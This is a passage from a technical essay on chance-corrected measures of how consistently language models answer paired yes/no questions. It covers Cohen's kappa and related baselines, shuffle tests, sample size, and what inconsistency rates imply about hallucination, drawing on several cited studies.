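Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s to measure how well people agree when they sort the same items into categories. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) gives the general formula as (Ao − Ae)/(1 − Ae), where Ao is the observed agreement and Ae is the agreement expected by chance. Substituting Ao = 1 − D and Ae = 1 − D0 turns this into 1 − D/D0. The best-known version is Cohen's kappa. Cohen's later weighted version lets researchers choose which combinations of answers count as disagreements, even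 two identical answers, so it covers both opposite pairs, where yes-yes is a contradiction, and implication pairs, where only yes-no is. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) applies the same correction to models that judge their own output.

### Four ways to set the baseline

Artstein and Poesio illustrate the main versions with two people who label 100 remarks and agree on 70 of them. A model answering 100 pairs of equivalent questions could produce the same counts: yes-yes on 20 pairs, no-no on 50, yes-no on 20 and no-yes on 10. Its inconsistency rate is 30%. It answers yes to 40% of the first questions and 30% of the second questions, or 35% overall.

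| Baseline | Question it answers | D0 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair coin (Bennett's S) | Does the model contradict itself less often than coin flips would? | 50% | 0.40 |
| Pooled yes-rate (Scott's pi) | Less often than a guesser with the same overall yes-rate? | 45.5% | 0.34 |
| Separate yes-rates for the first and second questions (Cohen's kappa) | Less often than a guesser with the same yes-rate in each position? | 46% | 0.35 |
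| Shuffled partners | Less often than if each answer had a random partner from another pair? | 46% on average | 0.35 |

The pooled yes-rate gives the biased-guesser baseline derived earlier. For equivalent pairs, the separate yes-rates, p1 and p2, give a baseline of p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1), which here is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46.

The choice between pooled and separate yes-rates has little effect in this example, but it can have a large one. The earlier guesser, which says yes to 90% of "north" questions and 10% of "south" questions, contradicts itself on 82% of equivalent pairs that join the two. If the "north" question always comes first, the pooled baseline is 50% and the score is −0.64, while separate yes-rates give a baseline of 82% and a score of 0. The negative score shows that the wording makes this guesser contradict itself more often than coin flips would, and the score of 0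 shows that its answers are unrelated to the facts.

Artstein and Poesio illustrate a similar distinction with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". They agree less often than two neutral analysts would, which counts against them if the aim is reproducible advice. But when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust. For an inconsistency rate, the pooled baseline is usually the better choice, because a model's users will encounter contradictions caused by wording as much as any other contradictions.

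The fair coin is the simplest baseline, but it ignores how often the model gives each answer. On equivalent pairs, a model that always says yes gets a perfect score of 1. If the baseline is calculated from the model's pooled yes-rate instead, the score is undefined, because the observed rate D and the baseline D0 are both zero. An evaluator can also inflate a fair-coin score by adding an option that the model never uses. Adding "unsure" as a third answer raises the baseline for equivalent pairs from 50% to 67%, so an inconsistency rate of 15% scores 0.78 instead of 0.70.

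### The same correction for accuracy

Replacing the inconsistency rate with the error rate gives a chance-corrected accuracy. *Unstable Intelligence* (Cicek, Ulu and colleagues, 2025) reports one for ChatGPT's predictions of research findings. The researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses, drawn from 127 articles in marketing and management journals, was true or false. Accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80% with GPT-5 mini in 2025. Random answers would be right half the time, so the researchers corrected the 80% to 60%, which is 1 − 0.20/0.50.

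They call this Cohen's kappa, but a fixed 50% baseline, equivalent to a fair coin, makes it Bennett's S. The difference matters because GPT-5 mini strongly favored "true". It was right about only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported. Even if it was right about every supported hypothesis, its overall accuracy of 80% means that at least 76% of the hypotheses were supported, so answering "true" every time would have scored at least 76%. From the same figures, Cohen's kappa is at most about 0.23.

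Cicek and colleagues also call the model's consistency poor, because it gave at least one wrong answer in ten tries on more than a quarter of the hypotheses. It got about half of those wrong all ten times, which is perfectly consistent. The model gave the same answer all ten times on 86.8% of the hypotheses.

### When the baseline contains the model's knowledge

Separate yes-rates have a serious trap. Suppose an evaluator writes opposite pairs and always puts the question whose true answer is yes first. A model that is 90% accurate, with independent errors, says yes to 90% of the first questions and 10% of the second. It contradicts itself when exactly one of its answers is wrong, so

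D = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

A guesser with the same separate yes-rates answers yes-yes on 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs and no-no on another 9%, so D0 is also 18% and the score is 0, the same as for guessing. If the guesser instead uses the pooled yes-rate of 50%, D0 is 50% and the score is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64.

The score of 0 is misleading. The model says yes more often to the first questions only because yes is correct, so the baseline already includes what the model knows. The correct answer is the same for every question in a given position, so the yes-rate there gives the model's accuracy, and kappa measures only whether the errors fall in the same pairs. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) used kappa for this purpose in *Beyond accuracy*, to test whether image classifiers and people make mistakes on the same pictures more often than their accuracies predict. In the paired test, a model that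 is 90% accurate and gets either both questions in a pair wrong or neither would have a kappa of 1, even though a tenth of its pairs would be consistent errors.

Randomizing which question counts as the first removes the problem. The true answer is then yes half the time in each position, both yes-rates are about 50%, and the model scores 0.64 with either baseline. If the two positions have different wordings, such as "north" and "south", the evaluator should keep each wording in its position and randomize the order of the places being compared. The separate yes-rates will then reflect a preference for one wording but not the model's knowledge.

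The pooled yes-rate can cause the same problem on equivalent pairs. If the true answer to every question is yes, a model that is 90% accurate has a yes-rate of 90% and a baseline of 18%, and it scores 0 again. The true answer should therefore be yes for half of the equivalent pairs. Opposite pairs are balanced automatically, as long as the evaluator calculates the yes-rate from the original answers. Standard software for Scott's pi counts matching answers as agreement, so an evaluator might first reverse every answer to the second question. In the example with fixed positions, the model would then appear to say yes 90% of the time in both positions, and its score would drop to 0.

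### The shuffle test

An evaluator can also estimate the baseline from the model's own answers, by giving each answer a random partner. The procedure for opposite or equivalent pairs is:

1. Calculate the observed inconsistency rate D.
2. Leave the answers to the first questions where they are, and randomly redistribute the answers to the second questions among the pairs.
3. Calculate the inconsistency rate again, with the same rule for what counts as a contradiction.
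4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 10,000 times. The average of the shuffled rates is D0.
5. Count the shuffles whose rate is as low as D or lower, add one, and divide by the number of shuffles plus one. The result is the p-value, which is small if random partners would seldom produce so few contradictions.

For the model with 30 contradictions in 100 equivalent pairs, the shuffled answers contradict each other on an average of 46 pairs. Less than 0.1% of shuffles produce 30 or fewer contradictions, so chance is a poor explanation for the model's consistency.

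The average rate over all possible shuffles is exactly Cohen's baseline, because each first answer is paired with each second answer equally often. The shuffle test therefore has the same problem when the true answers depend on position. But it also shows how much the rate varies by chance, without a formula for each kind of pair. If a test has several kinds of pairs, the evaluator should shuffle answers only within each kind.

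Shuffling across topics can make a guesser look knowledgeable. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of questions about rivers and 10% of questions about salt flats, regardless of the facts. It contradicts itself on 18% of equivalent pairs in each topic. If the test has as many pairs about rivers as about salt flats, shuffling across topics gives a baseline of 50%, and the guesser scores 0.64. Shuffling within each topic gives a baseline of 18% and a score of 0.

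Klein and colleagues simulate the guessers instead. They draw plausible values for each responder's underlying rate, generate independent answers at those rates, and count how often the corrected score is as extreme as the observed one. This accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated rates.

### When one answer dominates

Chance-corrected scores can become unstable when nearly all the answers are the same, because D0 is then small and a few contradictions can change the ratio greatly.

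In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had two tax-law experts rate a model's summaries of 28 legal issues from 1 to 5. The experts gave the same rating for form 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, but kappa was −0.11.

The published averages show how this happened. One expert gave a 4 to four summaries, the other gave a 4 to two different summaries, and every other rating was a 5. The experts disagreed on six summaries, slightly more than the chance baseline of 5.4. If just one of those 4s had gone to a summary the other expert also rated 4, kappa would have been +0.26.

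Piccioli and colleagues relied instead on a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which was 0.98 for the same ratings. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) also reports a Gwet coefficient beside kappa, in case one label is much more common than the other. In that study, a human and an AI judge gave the same label to 97 of 100 items. Neither label was much more common, and both coefficients were 0.94.

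Gwet's coefficient is a poor choice for detecting a yes/no bias. For two possible answers, it sets the expected agreement at 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes answers, and this value shrinks as one answer becomes more common. A guesser that says yes 90% of the time contradicts itself on 18% of equivalent pairs, but Gwet's formula sets the chance rate of contradiction at 82%, so the guesser scores 0.78. Such a high score may be reasonable for experts who rate most summaries 5 because the summaries are good, but not for a model that may be saying yes to everything.

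Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's low values on similar grounds. When one answer is very common, responders can agree often without distinguishing between cases, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare answer. In the Hob-VL test, GLM-4.6V-FlashX said yes to nearly every ordinary-language question. Its inconsistency rate of 1.67%, against a baseline of about 2.8%, gives a score of about 0.40, which means that when the model said no to one question, it also said no to the equivalent question only about 40% of the time.

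Opposite pairs mostly avoid this instability because their pooled baseline is never below 50%. For other kinds of pairs, the evaluator should report D, D0 and the number of contradictions next to the score.

### Consistency relative to accuracy

A more accurate model has fewer opportunities to contradict itself. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (Johnson and Marasović, 2023) therefore compares a model with hypothetical models of the same accuracy. The paper uses "consistency" to mean paired accuracy.

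Suppose a model answers a of the 2n questions in n pairs correctly. If those correct answers fell at random among the questions, the probability of exactly c fully correct pairs would be

P(c) = C(n, c) × C(n − c, a − 2c) × 2^(a − 2c) / C(2n, a),

where C(n, c) is the number of ways to choose c items from n. The numerator counts the ways to choose the c fully correct pairs, then the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and then which answer in each of those is correct. The denominator counts all the ways to place a correct answers. Relative consistency is the sum of these probabilities up to the model's own number of fully correct pairs. A value of 90% means that 90% of random arrangements would have no more fully correct pairs than the model does.

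Johnson and Marasović compare two models on 100 pairs. The first has 65% accuracy and answers both questions correctly on 45 pairs, while the second has 75% accuracy and answers both correctly on 55. The second model is more useful, but its relative consistency is 37.1%, compared with 93.0% for the first.

If the pairs are opposite or equivalent, both models contradict themselves on 40% of them. Coin-flipping would give 50%, so both have a chance-corrected consistency of 0.20. But if correct answers were spread randomly across the questions, a model would contradict itself on about 46% of pairs at 65% accuracy and 38% at 75% accuracy. The less accurate model is therefore more consistent than its accuracy predicts, and the other is slightly less consistent. The less accurate model's higher-than-predicted consistency isn't necessarily a strength, because it gets both questions wrong on 15 pairs,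 compared with only 5 for the other model.

Relative consistency can also separate models with similar paired accuracy. Johnson and Marasović recalculated older results for a grammar parser and a reading-comprehension model, which had paired accuracies of 17.3% and 17.6%. The parser had 55.3% accuracy and a relative consistency near zero, while the reading model had 40.1% accuracy and a relative consistency of 97.8%.

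Relative consistency is a percentile, so it depends on the size of the test as well as on the model. With 1,000 pairs instead of 100, the model with 65% accuracy and 45% paired accuracy would score above 99.9% instead of 93.0%. The calculation also treats all questions as equally hard, which Johnson and Marasović acknowledge is unrealistic. If a model answers half the pairs correctly and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is 75% and it gets both questions right in about 62 of 100 pairs. Its relative consistency would be over 99%, only because some pairs were easier than others.

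### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a model contradicts itself on 42 of 100 opposite pairs. Answering by flipping a fair coin would produce 50 contradictions on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The observed count is (42 − 50)/5 = −1.6 standard deviations from that baseline. Coin flips would give a count at least that far from 50, in either direction, more than one time in ten, so the result is compatible with guessing.

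With 168 contradictions in 400 pairs, the rate is still 42%, but coin-flipping would produce 200 contradictions on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The result is now 3.2 standard deviations below the baseline, and coin-flipping would produce a count this low less than one time in 500.

Both results have a chance-corrected consistency of 0.16. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.35 with 100 pairs, and from 0.06 to 0.26 with 400. Detecting a smaller effect takes more pairs. An evaluator needs about 780 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 45% from a baseline of 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

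Beating the baseline is a low bar. Artstein and Poesio cite Cohen's remark that agreement beyond chance is "trivial", because researchers usually expect much more. A model that contradicts itself on 42% of opposite pairs is unreliable, however many pairs confirm that rate. The confidence interval is more useful than the significance test because it shows how far the model is from perfect consistency as well as from chance.

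If D0 comes from the model's yes-rate, it has sampling error too, which bootstrapping takes into account. The evaluator draws pairs at random from the original set, allowing repeats and keeping both answers in a pair together, until the new set is the same size as the original. The evaluator then recalculates D, the yes-rate, D0 and the score, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, such intervals were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. When they reanalyzed published comparisons of image models with people, many reported differences between models were not statistically significant.

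Evaluators who compare many models should also expect some false positives. Testing 20 pure guessers at the 5% level produces one significant result on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across all comparisons, so users cannot apply the correction only to a favorable selection.

### Pairs that share a topic

These calculations treat every pair as independent, but several pairs often concern the same subject. If a model has the wrong location for the Ajay River, it may contradict itself on every pair that mentions the river. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to adjust the standard error for such clusters. The adjustment counts a cluster as one observation if its results are always identical, and changes nothing if they are unrelated.

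The 400 pairs in the example might be four rewordings of each of 100 comparisons. If the model behaved the same way on all four, the test would contain only 100 independent observations, and the result would be −1.6 standard deviations from the baseline instead of −3.2. That is no stronger evidence than the smaller test gave. With a correlation of 0.3 between rewordings, the result would be about −2.3.

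The simplest remedy is to resample whole topics in the bootstrap, keeping all the pairs on a topic together. Repeated answers to the same question also need to be kept together, as *evalci* points out, because they add little information about how the model would do on other questions. Drawing ten answers per question helps separate noise from stable contradictions, but 100 pairs still count as 100, not 1,000.

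Piccioli and colleagues used this method to estimate how often their model fabricated legal references. Of 264 citations extracted from 50 court judgments, 31 (11.7%) were hallucinated. Resampling whole judgments gave a 95% interval of 6.6% to 17.8%. Treating the citations as independent would have given an interval roughly a third narrower, about 7.9% to 15.6%.

Ignoring such dependence and other sources of uncertainty can cause a larger error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the test with 400 pairs, the result would be only 1.3 to 1.9 standard deviations below the baseline, and guessing could still explain it.

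## What an inconsistency rate says about hallucination

An inconsistency rate well below the chance-level baseline shows that a model is not simply guessing. It doesn't show the answers are true, because a model can avoid contradictions by repeating the same falsehood. The rate does limit how many answers can be false.

In an opposite or equivalent pair, a contradiction means that exactly one answer is false. If the answers are consistent, either both are true or both are false. Let D be the inconsistency rate and C the share of consistent errors. A test with n pairs has 2n answers, of which nD + 2nC are false, so

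error rate = (nD + 2nC)/(2n) = D/2 + C.

The share C can be anything from 0 to 1 − D, so the error rate lies between D/2 and 1 − D/2. An inconsistency rate of 20%, for example, is compatible with any error rate from 10% to 90%. The range is widest for a model that never contradicts itself, because its answers could be all true or all false. A model that contradicts itself on every pair must have an error rate of exactly 50%, because one answer in each pair is false.

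For implication and exclusive pairs, the minimum is also D/2, but the maximum is 100% because both answers in a contradictory pair can be false. The Salar de Arizaro is in Argentina, so a model makes two errors if it answers "yes" to both "Is it wholly in Chile?" and "Is it wholly in Bolivia?"

An evaluator can calculate the lower limit without an answer key, even for questions nobody can check. If the pairs are sound and the answers contradict each other on 20% of them, at least 10% of the answers are false.

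### Known, guessed and misbelieved facts

To narrow the range, an evaluator has to assume something about where the contradictions come from. A simple model sorts the facts in a test into three kinds:

- Known: the model answers both questions correctly.
- Guessed: its answers don't depend on the fact, so it contradicts itself at the chance-level baseline, D0.
- Misbelieved: it has a settled false answer, so both answers are false and agree with each other.

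Only guessed facts produce contradictions, so the share of facts the model guesses on is D/D0, the observed inconsistency rate divided by the chance rate. The chance-corrected consistency, 1 − D/D0, is the share on which the model has a settled answer, right or wrong. If half the guesses are false, the error rate is the share with a settled wrong answer plus half the guessed share.

Suppose two models each contradict themselves on 10% of opposite pairs, and that each guess is an independent fair coin flip. Two such guesses contradict each other half the time, so both models must be guessing on 20% of the facts. Yet one model could have no false beliefs while the other has false beliefs about 30% of the facts.

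| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known facts | 80% | 50% |
| Guessed facts | 20% | 20% |
| Misbelieved facts | 0% | 30% |
| Inconsistency rate | 10% | 10% |
| Chance-corrected consistency | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Consistent errors | 5% | 35% |
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |

We can't tell these models apart by their inconsistency rate, but we could by checking their answers to a random sample of the questions against an answer key. If a model guesses as if flipping a fair coin, half of its guesses are wrong and half of its guessed pairs are inconsistent. The inconsistency rate, D, therefore equals the error rate due to guessing, and subtracting D from the total error rate gives the share of questions on which the model believes the wrong answer.

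Jiang and Zhai's harder test, with 2,048 names, shows how this estimate works and how it can fail. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 contradicted itself in 17.5% of pairs and was wrong 41% of the time. That would mean it guessed on 35% of pairs, held a false belief on 23.5% and knew the answer on 41.5%. With no reasoning, it contradicted itself in 39.5% of pairs but was wrong only 33% of the time, which gives an impossible false-belief share of −6.5%. Something besides fair guessing must have added contradictions, perhaps a yes/no bias or a wording the model handled badly. The low-effort estimate rests on the same assumptions, so it is only a rough guide.

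The baseline also has to match how the model answers when it guesses, which its overall yes-rate may not show. For the earlier model that knows half the facts and says yes to everything else, a baseline calculated from the overall yes-rate would put the guessed share at 80%. Every guessed pair is inconsistent, so the right baseline is 100%, which gives the correct share of 50%.

### How accuracy and shared errors combine

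Another formula links the inconsistency rate to accuracy without sorting the facts. Suppose a model answers each question in an opposite or equivalent pair correctly with probability a, and let r be the correlation between getting one right and getting the other right. The probability that both are right is then a^2 + r × a(1 − a). Exactly one is right with probability 2 × (a − the probability that both are), so

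D = 2a(1 − a)(1 − r).

If errors on the two questions in a pair are independent, r is 0, and a model with 90% accuracy contradicts itself on 18% of pairs. If r is 0.5, the same model contradicts itself on 9% of pairs. If the model always gets both questions wrong whenever it gets one wrong, r is 1 and it never contradicts itself.

Shared beliefs raise r because a model that places the Ajay River in the wrong hemisphere, for example, is likely to get both questions about it wrong. In the example above, r is 0.44 for Model A and 0.79 for Model B, which is why the two models have the same inconsistency rate even though Model B makes four times as many errors.

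A bias toward yes or no lowers r on opposite pairs, because giving the same answer to both questions makes one right and the other wrong. If a model always says yes, r is −1. On equivalent pairs the bias raises r, because the same answer is either right for both questions or wrong for both.

A falling inconsistency rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy has improved. If D falls from 18% to 9% in a new version of a model, accuracy may have risen from 90% to 95% with r still at 0. It may also have stayed at 90% while r rose to 0.5, or dropped to 70% while r rose to 0.79.

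### Is a forced guess a hallucination?

Suppose a model contradicts itself on half of the pairs of opposite questions in a test, the rate expected from coin flips. Half of its answers are false, which is no better than guessing, but it is debatable whether the model is hallucinating.

The case for calling this hallucination is that the model stated every answer as fact. Someone who asked only whether the Ajay is south of the Salar might get a false yes, with no warning that the model was unsure. OpenAI's definition, "plausible but false statements", covers that answer regardless of why it is false.

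The argument against calling these errors hallucinations is that the test demanded a guess. Kim and colleagues would reserve the term for confident errors, and a bare yes or no expresses no particular confidence when the model has no other option. A student who marks "true" at random in an exam isn't claiming to know the answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) similarly hold, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that a wrong guess is not overconfidence if the prompt tells the model to give its best guess.

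An evaluator can settle much of this disagreement by changing the prompt to allow "I don't know", stating that a wrong answer will be penalized more than an abstention, and asking the same pairs again. If the model now abstains on the pairs where it used to contradict itself, the forced choice was causing the contradictions. If it still answers yes to both questions, it is giving a false answer when it could have abstained, which is hard to call anything but hallucination. The result may depend on the settings, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered "unknown" much more often with a small thinking budget than with a large one.

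Psychologists have the same trouble separating guesses from beliefs. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo argue that inconsistent answers to a question such as "What share of the world's airports are in the United States?" may not reflect beliefs. They asked 500 people sets of three related multiple-choice questions, with "I don't know" as an option to discourage guessing. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair.

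In that order, which hides the connection, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers across the sets, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Many of the people who contradicted themselves therefore seem to have had the relevant knowledge but not thought of it in time. Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy, since only 27% of people in the harder order and 39% in the easier one gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

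### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination partly on how researchers score models. They reviewed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority grade each answer as right or wrong and count an abstention as wrong. Guessing instead of abstaining can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it, so developers who choose models by their scores will favor the ones that guess.

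Their remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. An answer with probability q of being right earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which beats abstaining only if

q > L/(1 + L).

Yes/no questions need a larger penalty for wrong answers than open questions, because a random guess is right half the time. With a penalty of L = 1, a guess scores 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining, so the penalty doesn't discourage guessing. With L = 3, a guess loses 1 point on average.

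Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions, with and without a simple consistency check. In the check, a model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Under ordinary scoring, the check reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the models scored better with the check at every penalty tested. With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering.

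This is good evidence that inconsistency can expose guesses on open questions, but on yes/no questions the same check would miss half of the pure guesses.

### From yes/no judgments to false statements

Kalai and colleagues also prove a link between judging statements and generating them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. The model's own probabilities serve as its verdicts: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For a model trained only to predict text, they show that

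rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that should be small after this training. The idea is that a model that assigns too much probability to false statements will also generate them. If it misclassifies 10% of the statements and the last two terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it generates will be false. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small because each person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones.

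An evaluator can't double a yes/no error rate to get a hallucination rate, even though an opposite pair resembles a small version of this test, with one true claim and one false one. If those two claims are the only possible statements, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. The theorem also concerns the probability a model gives to a statement, which may not match its reply when asked whether the statement is true. The theorem holds for any model, but δ may not be small once later training has taught a model to decline questions.

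The theorem does support the looser inference that a model will tend to invent birthdays when it writes freely if it can't tell true ones from false ones and hasn't learned to abstain. Near-chance inconsistency on a topic is therefore a reason to test the model's open-ended answers on that topic.

### Errors that repeat

Many hallucination detectors sample several answers to a question and look for disagreement, so, like paired questions, they miss errors that a model repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, recorded each model's most likely answer to questions about science and trivia, then drew 15 more answers at random. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing.

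In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Of the three kinds of facts, the larger models seem to have fewer that they guess at but no fewer that they consistently get wrong, so their inconsistency rates would fall faster than their error rates.

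Tan and colleagues scored detectors by how often they rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between samples, scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from what semantic entropy measures, since 16 matching answers don't vary in meaning.

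One detector that doesn't rely on disagreement, a classifier trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.92 on science errors that varied but 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding the internal activity of a second model as it read the same answer raised the lower score to 0.87. Different models also seldom make the same errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing models may therefore catch errors that asking a single model paired questions cannot.

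Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options, reordered the worked examples or paraphrased the question in eight multiple-choice benchmarks, and measured how often 16 open-weight models changed their answers. Accuracy barely changed, even though individual answers did. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct both had an accuracy of about 35%, but Llama 2 changed its answer on 60.5% of the questions and Llama 3 on 31.0%.

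They also found that the kind of error depends on the subject. Most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, stayed the same under different prompts. Errors on Med-HALT were far more likely to change, which suggests guessing. So a low inconsistency rate is least reassuring on topics where the training data contain popular myths.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude that detectors pick up consistency rather than correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. They tested four detectors on three benchmarks, and in 11 of the 12 combinations the average detector score differed significantly between stable and unstable answers. In 6 of the 12, it also differed significantly between correct and incorrect answers. On TruthfulQA, where repeated errors dominate, none of the four detectors separated correct from incorrect answers.

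Giving the models access to Wikipedia made more of their answers both correct and stable. It also made some repeated errors unstable, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. Adding a search tool could therefore raise a model's inconsistency rate while reducing its false answers.

### Errors despite knowing the facts

A model can also answer a question correctly but get the same fact wrong in another context. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly, then put each one after an introduction that made errors more likely. In one introduction, a child asked for help with a school project, and in another, two students were taking a test they only needed to pass.

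Some of the models' answers became wrong, and 10% to 40% of these errors came with high certainty. The cutoff for high certainty was the value that best separated correct answers from errors. The introductions were designed to cause mistakes, so these figures don't measure how common such errors are in normal use. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the two settings shared 27% of the high-certainty errors (with certainty measured by the probability of the answer), compared with 3.6% for same-sized random selections of errors, so the errors were not random noise.

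These results don't fit neatly into the three kinds of facts, because the same fact counts as known under one prompt and apparently as misbelieved under another. If both questions in a pair use the same plain prompt, their answers probably won't show the change.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar gap in newer models. Each of their 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one out. The model had to choose between the two names. Hu and colleagues asked separately about the deciding fact for each scientist, to check whether the model knew it.

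| Model and setting | Wrong choices, all questions | Both facts answered correctly | Wrong choices when both facts were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 59.52% | 34.46% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.76% | 85.54% | 7.91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% |

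Sonnet with low thinking made 61% of its wrong choices after answering both factual questions correctly. An evaluator who saw only those factual answers would have found nothing wrong. Gemini's low rates need some caution, because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

Lucky guesses could account for part of this. If each factual question has two possible answers and Sonnet fails only when it guesses at both, then getting at least one wrong on 23.66% of the items means it guessed on about 32% of them and got both right by luck on about 8%. If it then chose the wrong scientist on half of those 8%, luck would explain about 4 of the 14.5 percentage points of errors that followed two correct answers, and most of those errors would still need another explanation.

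Hu and colleagues suggest that strong associations from training override the deciding fact. Their data rule out the simplest version of this, a preference for the more famous scientist, because every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Retrieval is clearly part of the problem, because Sonnet's error rate with low thinking fell to 0.17% when the prompt included full profiles of both scientists.

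The models had to choose one of two names, so here too some of the wrong choices may have been forced guesses. Adding an option to abstain would show how many of those choices the models would still make when they didn't have to pick a name.

### When approving everything counts as consistent

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether models judge their own work consistently. A model first wrote text to a specification, such as an example of a concept or a correct answer with a deliberately flawed explanation, and then judged whether the text met it. The study covered ten models, 12 kinds of test and 491 concepts, with 3,951 scored cases.

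Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected every test score for chance. Ten of the tests ended in a yes/no judgment, for which they set the chance level at 50%. In the other two, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make a particular option correct, then tried to answer it. The chance level for those was 20% or 25%.

| What the model wrote and then judged | Agreement, all models | Corrected score, all models | Corrected score, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
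| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A correct answer with correct reasoning | 83% | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| A correct answer with incomplete reasoning | 46% | −0.08 | −0.54 |
| An example with a list of true attributes | 89% | 0.78 | −0.23 |
| An example with at least one wrong attribute | 96% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A list of true examples | 80% | 0.60 | −0.48 |

A score below zero means the model rejected its own work more often than a coin flip would. Sonnet did this with most of its lists of true examples, and Mistral Large scored −0.44 when judging its own invalid examples. Randomness explains little of this, because when Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 cases five times each, a judgment matched the most common judgment for its case 92% of the time on average.

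A model can get a negative score even when its judgments are correct. If Sonnet's list of examples contained a mistake, rejecting the list was right. A model asked for incomplete reasoning may accidentally write a complete explanation, and it then loses credit for correctly calling it complete. Mancoridis and Hitzig checked whether the outputs followed the format instructions, but not whether they had the intended property.

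A high score is just as hard to interpret. In all ten yes/no tests, yes is the consistent answer, even when the model has to find a fault. For an invalid example, the model is asked whether the text is an invalid example. The agreement rate on these tests is therefore the share of yes answers, and a model that always answered yes would score 1. If it performed at chance on the two multiple-choice tests, its average over all 12 would be 0.83, higher than the average of 0.66 in the study's clinical analysis.

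Correcting for the yes-rate can't fix this. A guesser that says yes with probability p would agree with itself with probability p, exactly as often as the model does, so every model would score 0. The tests need some questions whose consistent answer is no, such as whether an invalid example is valid. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating consistency from a tendency to say yes needs more work. But Sonnet's agreement ranged from 23% to 100% depending on the test, so the models weren't saying yes to everything.

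Mancoridis and Hitzig's main finding is that more consistent models made more clinical mistakes. They used 215 clinician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations. For each model and each of 49 medical concepts, they measured how many of the related mistakes the model repeated, and compared this with the model's consistency and its accuracy on medical exam questions.

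Among models with the same exam accuracy, a consistency score 0.1 higher was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (logistic coefficient 1.116). This association was statistically significant (p = 0.036, allowing for similarities within each model and concept), but it came from differences between models. Within a single model, mistakes were not significantly more likely on the concepts where it was more consistent (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66).

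The finding therefore rests on a comparison of at most ten models, which differ in many other ways. Without the test of incomplete reasoning, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and is no longer significant by the stricter method. A tendency to say yes could produce the association by itself, if models with that tendency both approve their own work and accept a patient's mistaken account of their symptoms. The study shows that a high consistency score does not guarantee safety, but it is weak evidence that consistency makes models less safe.

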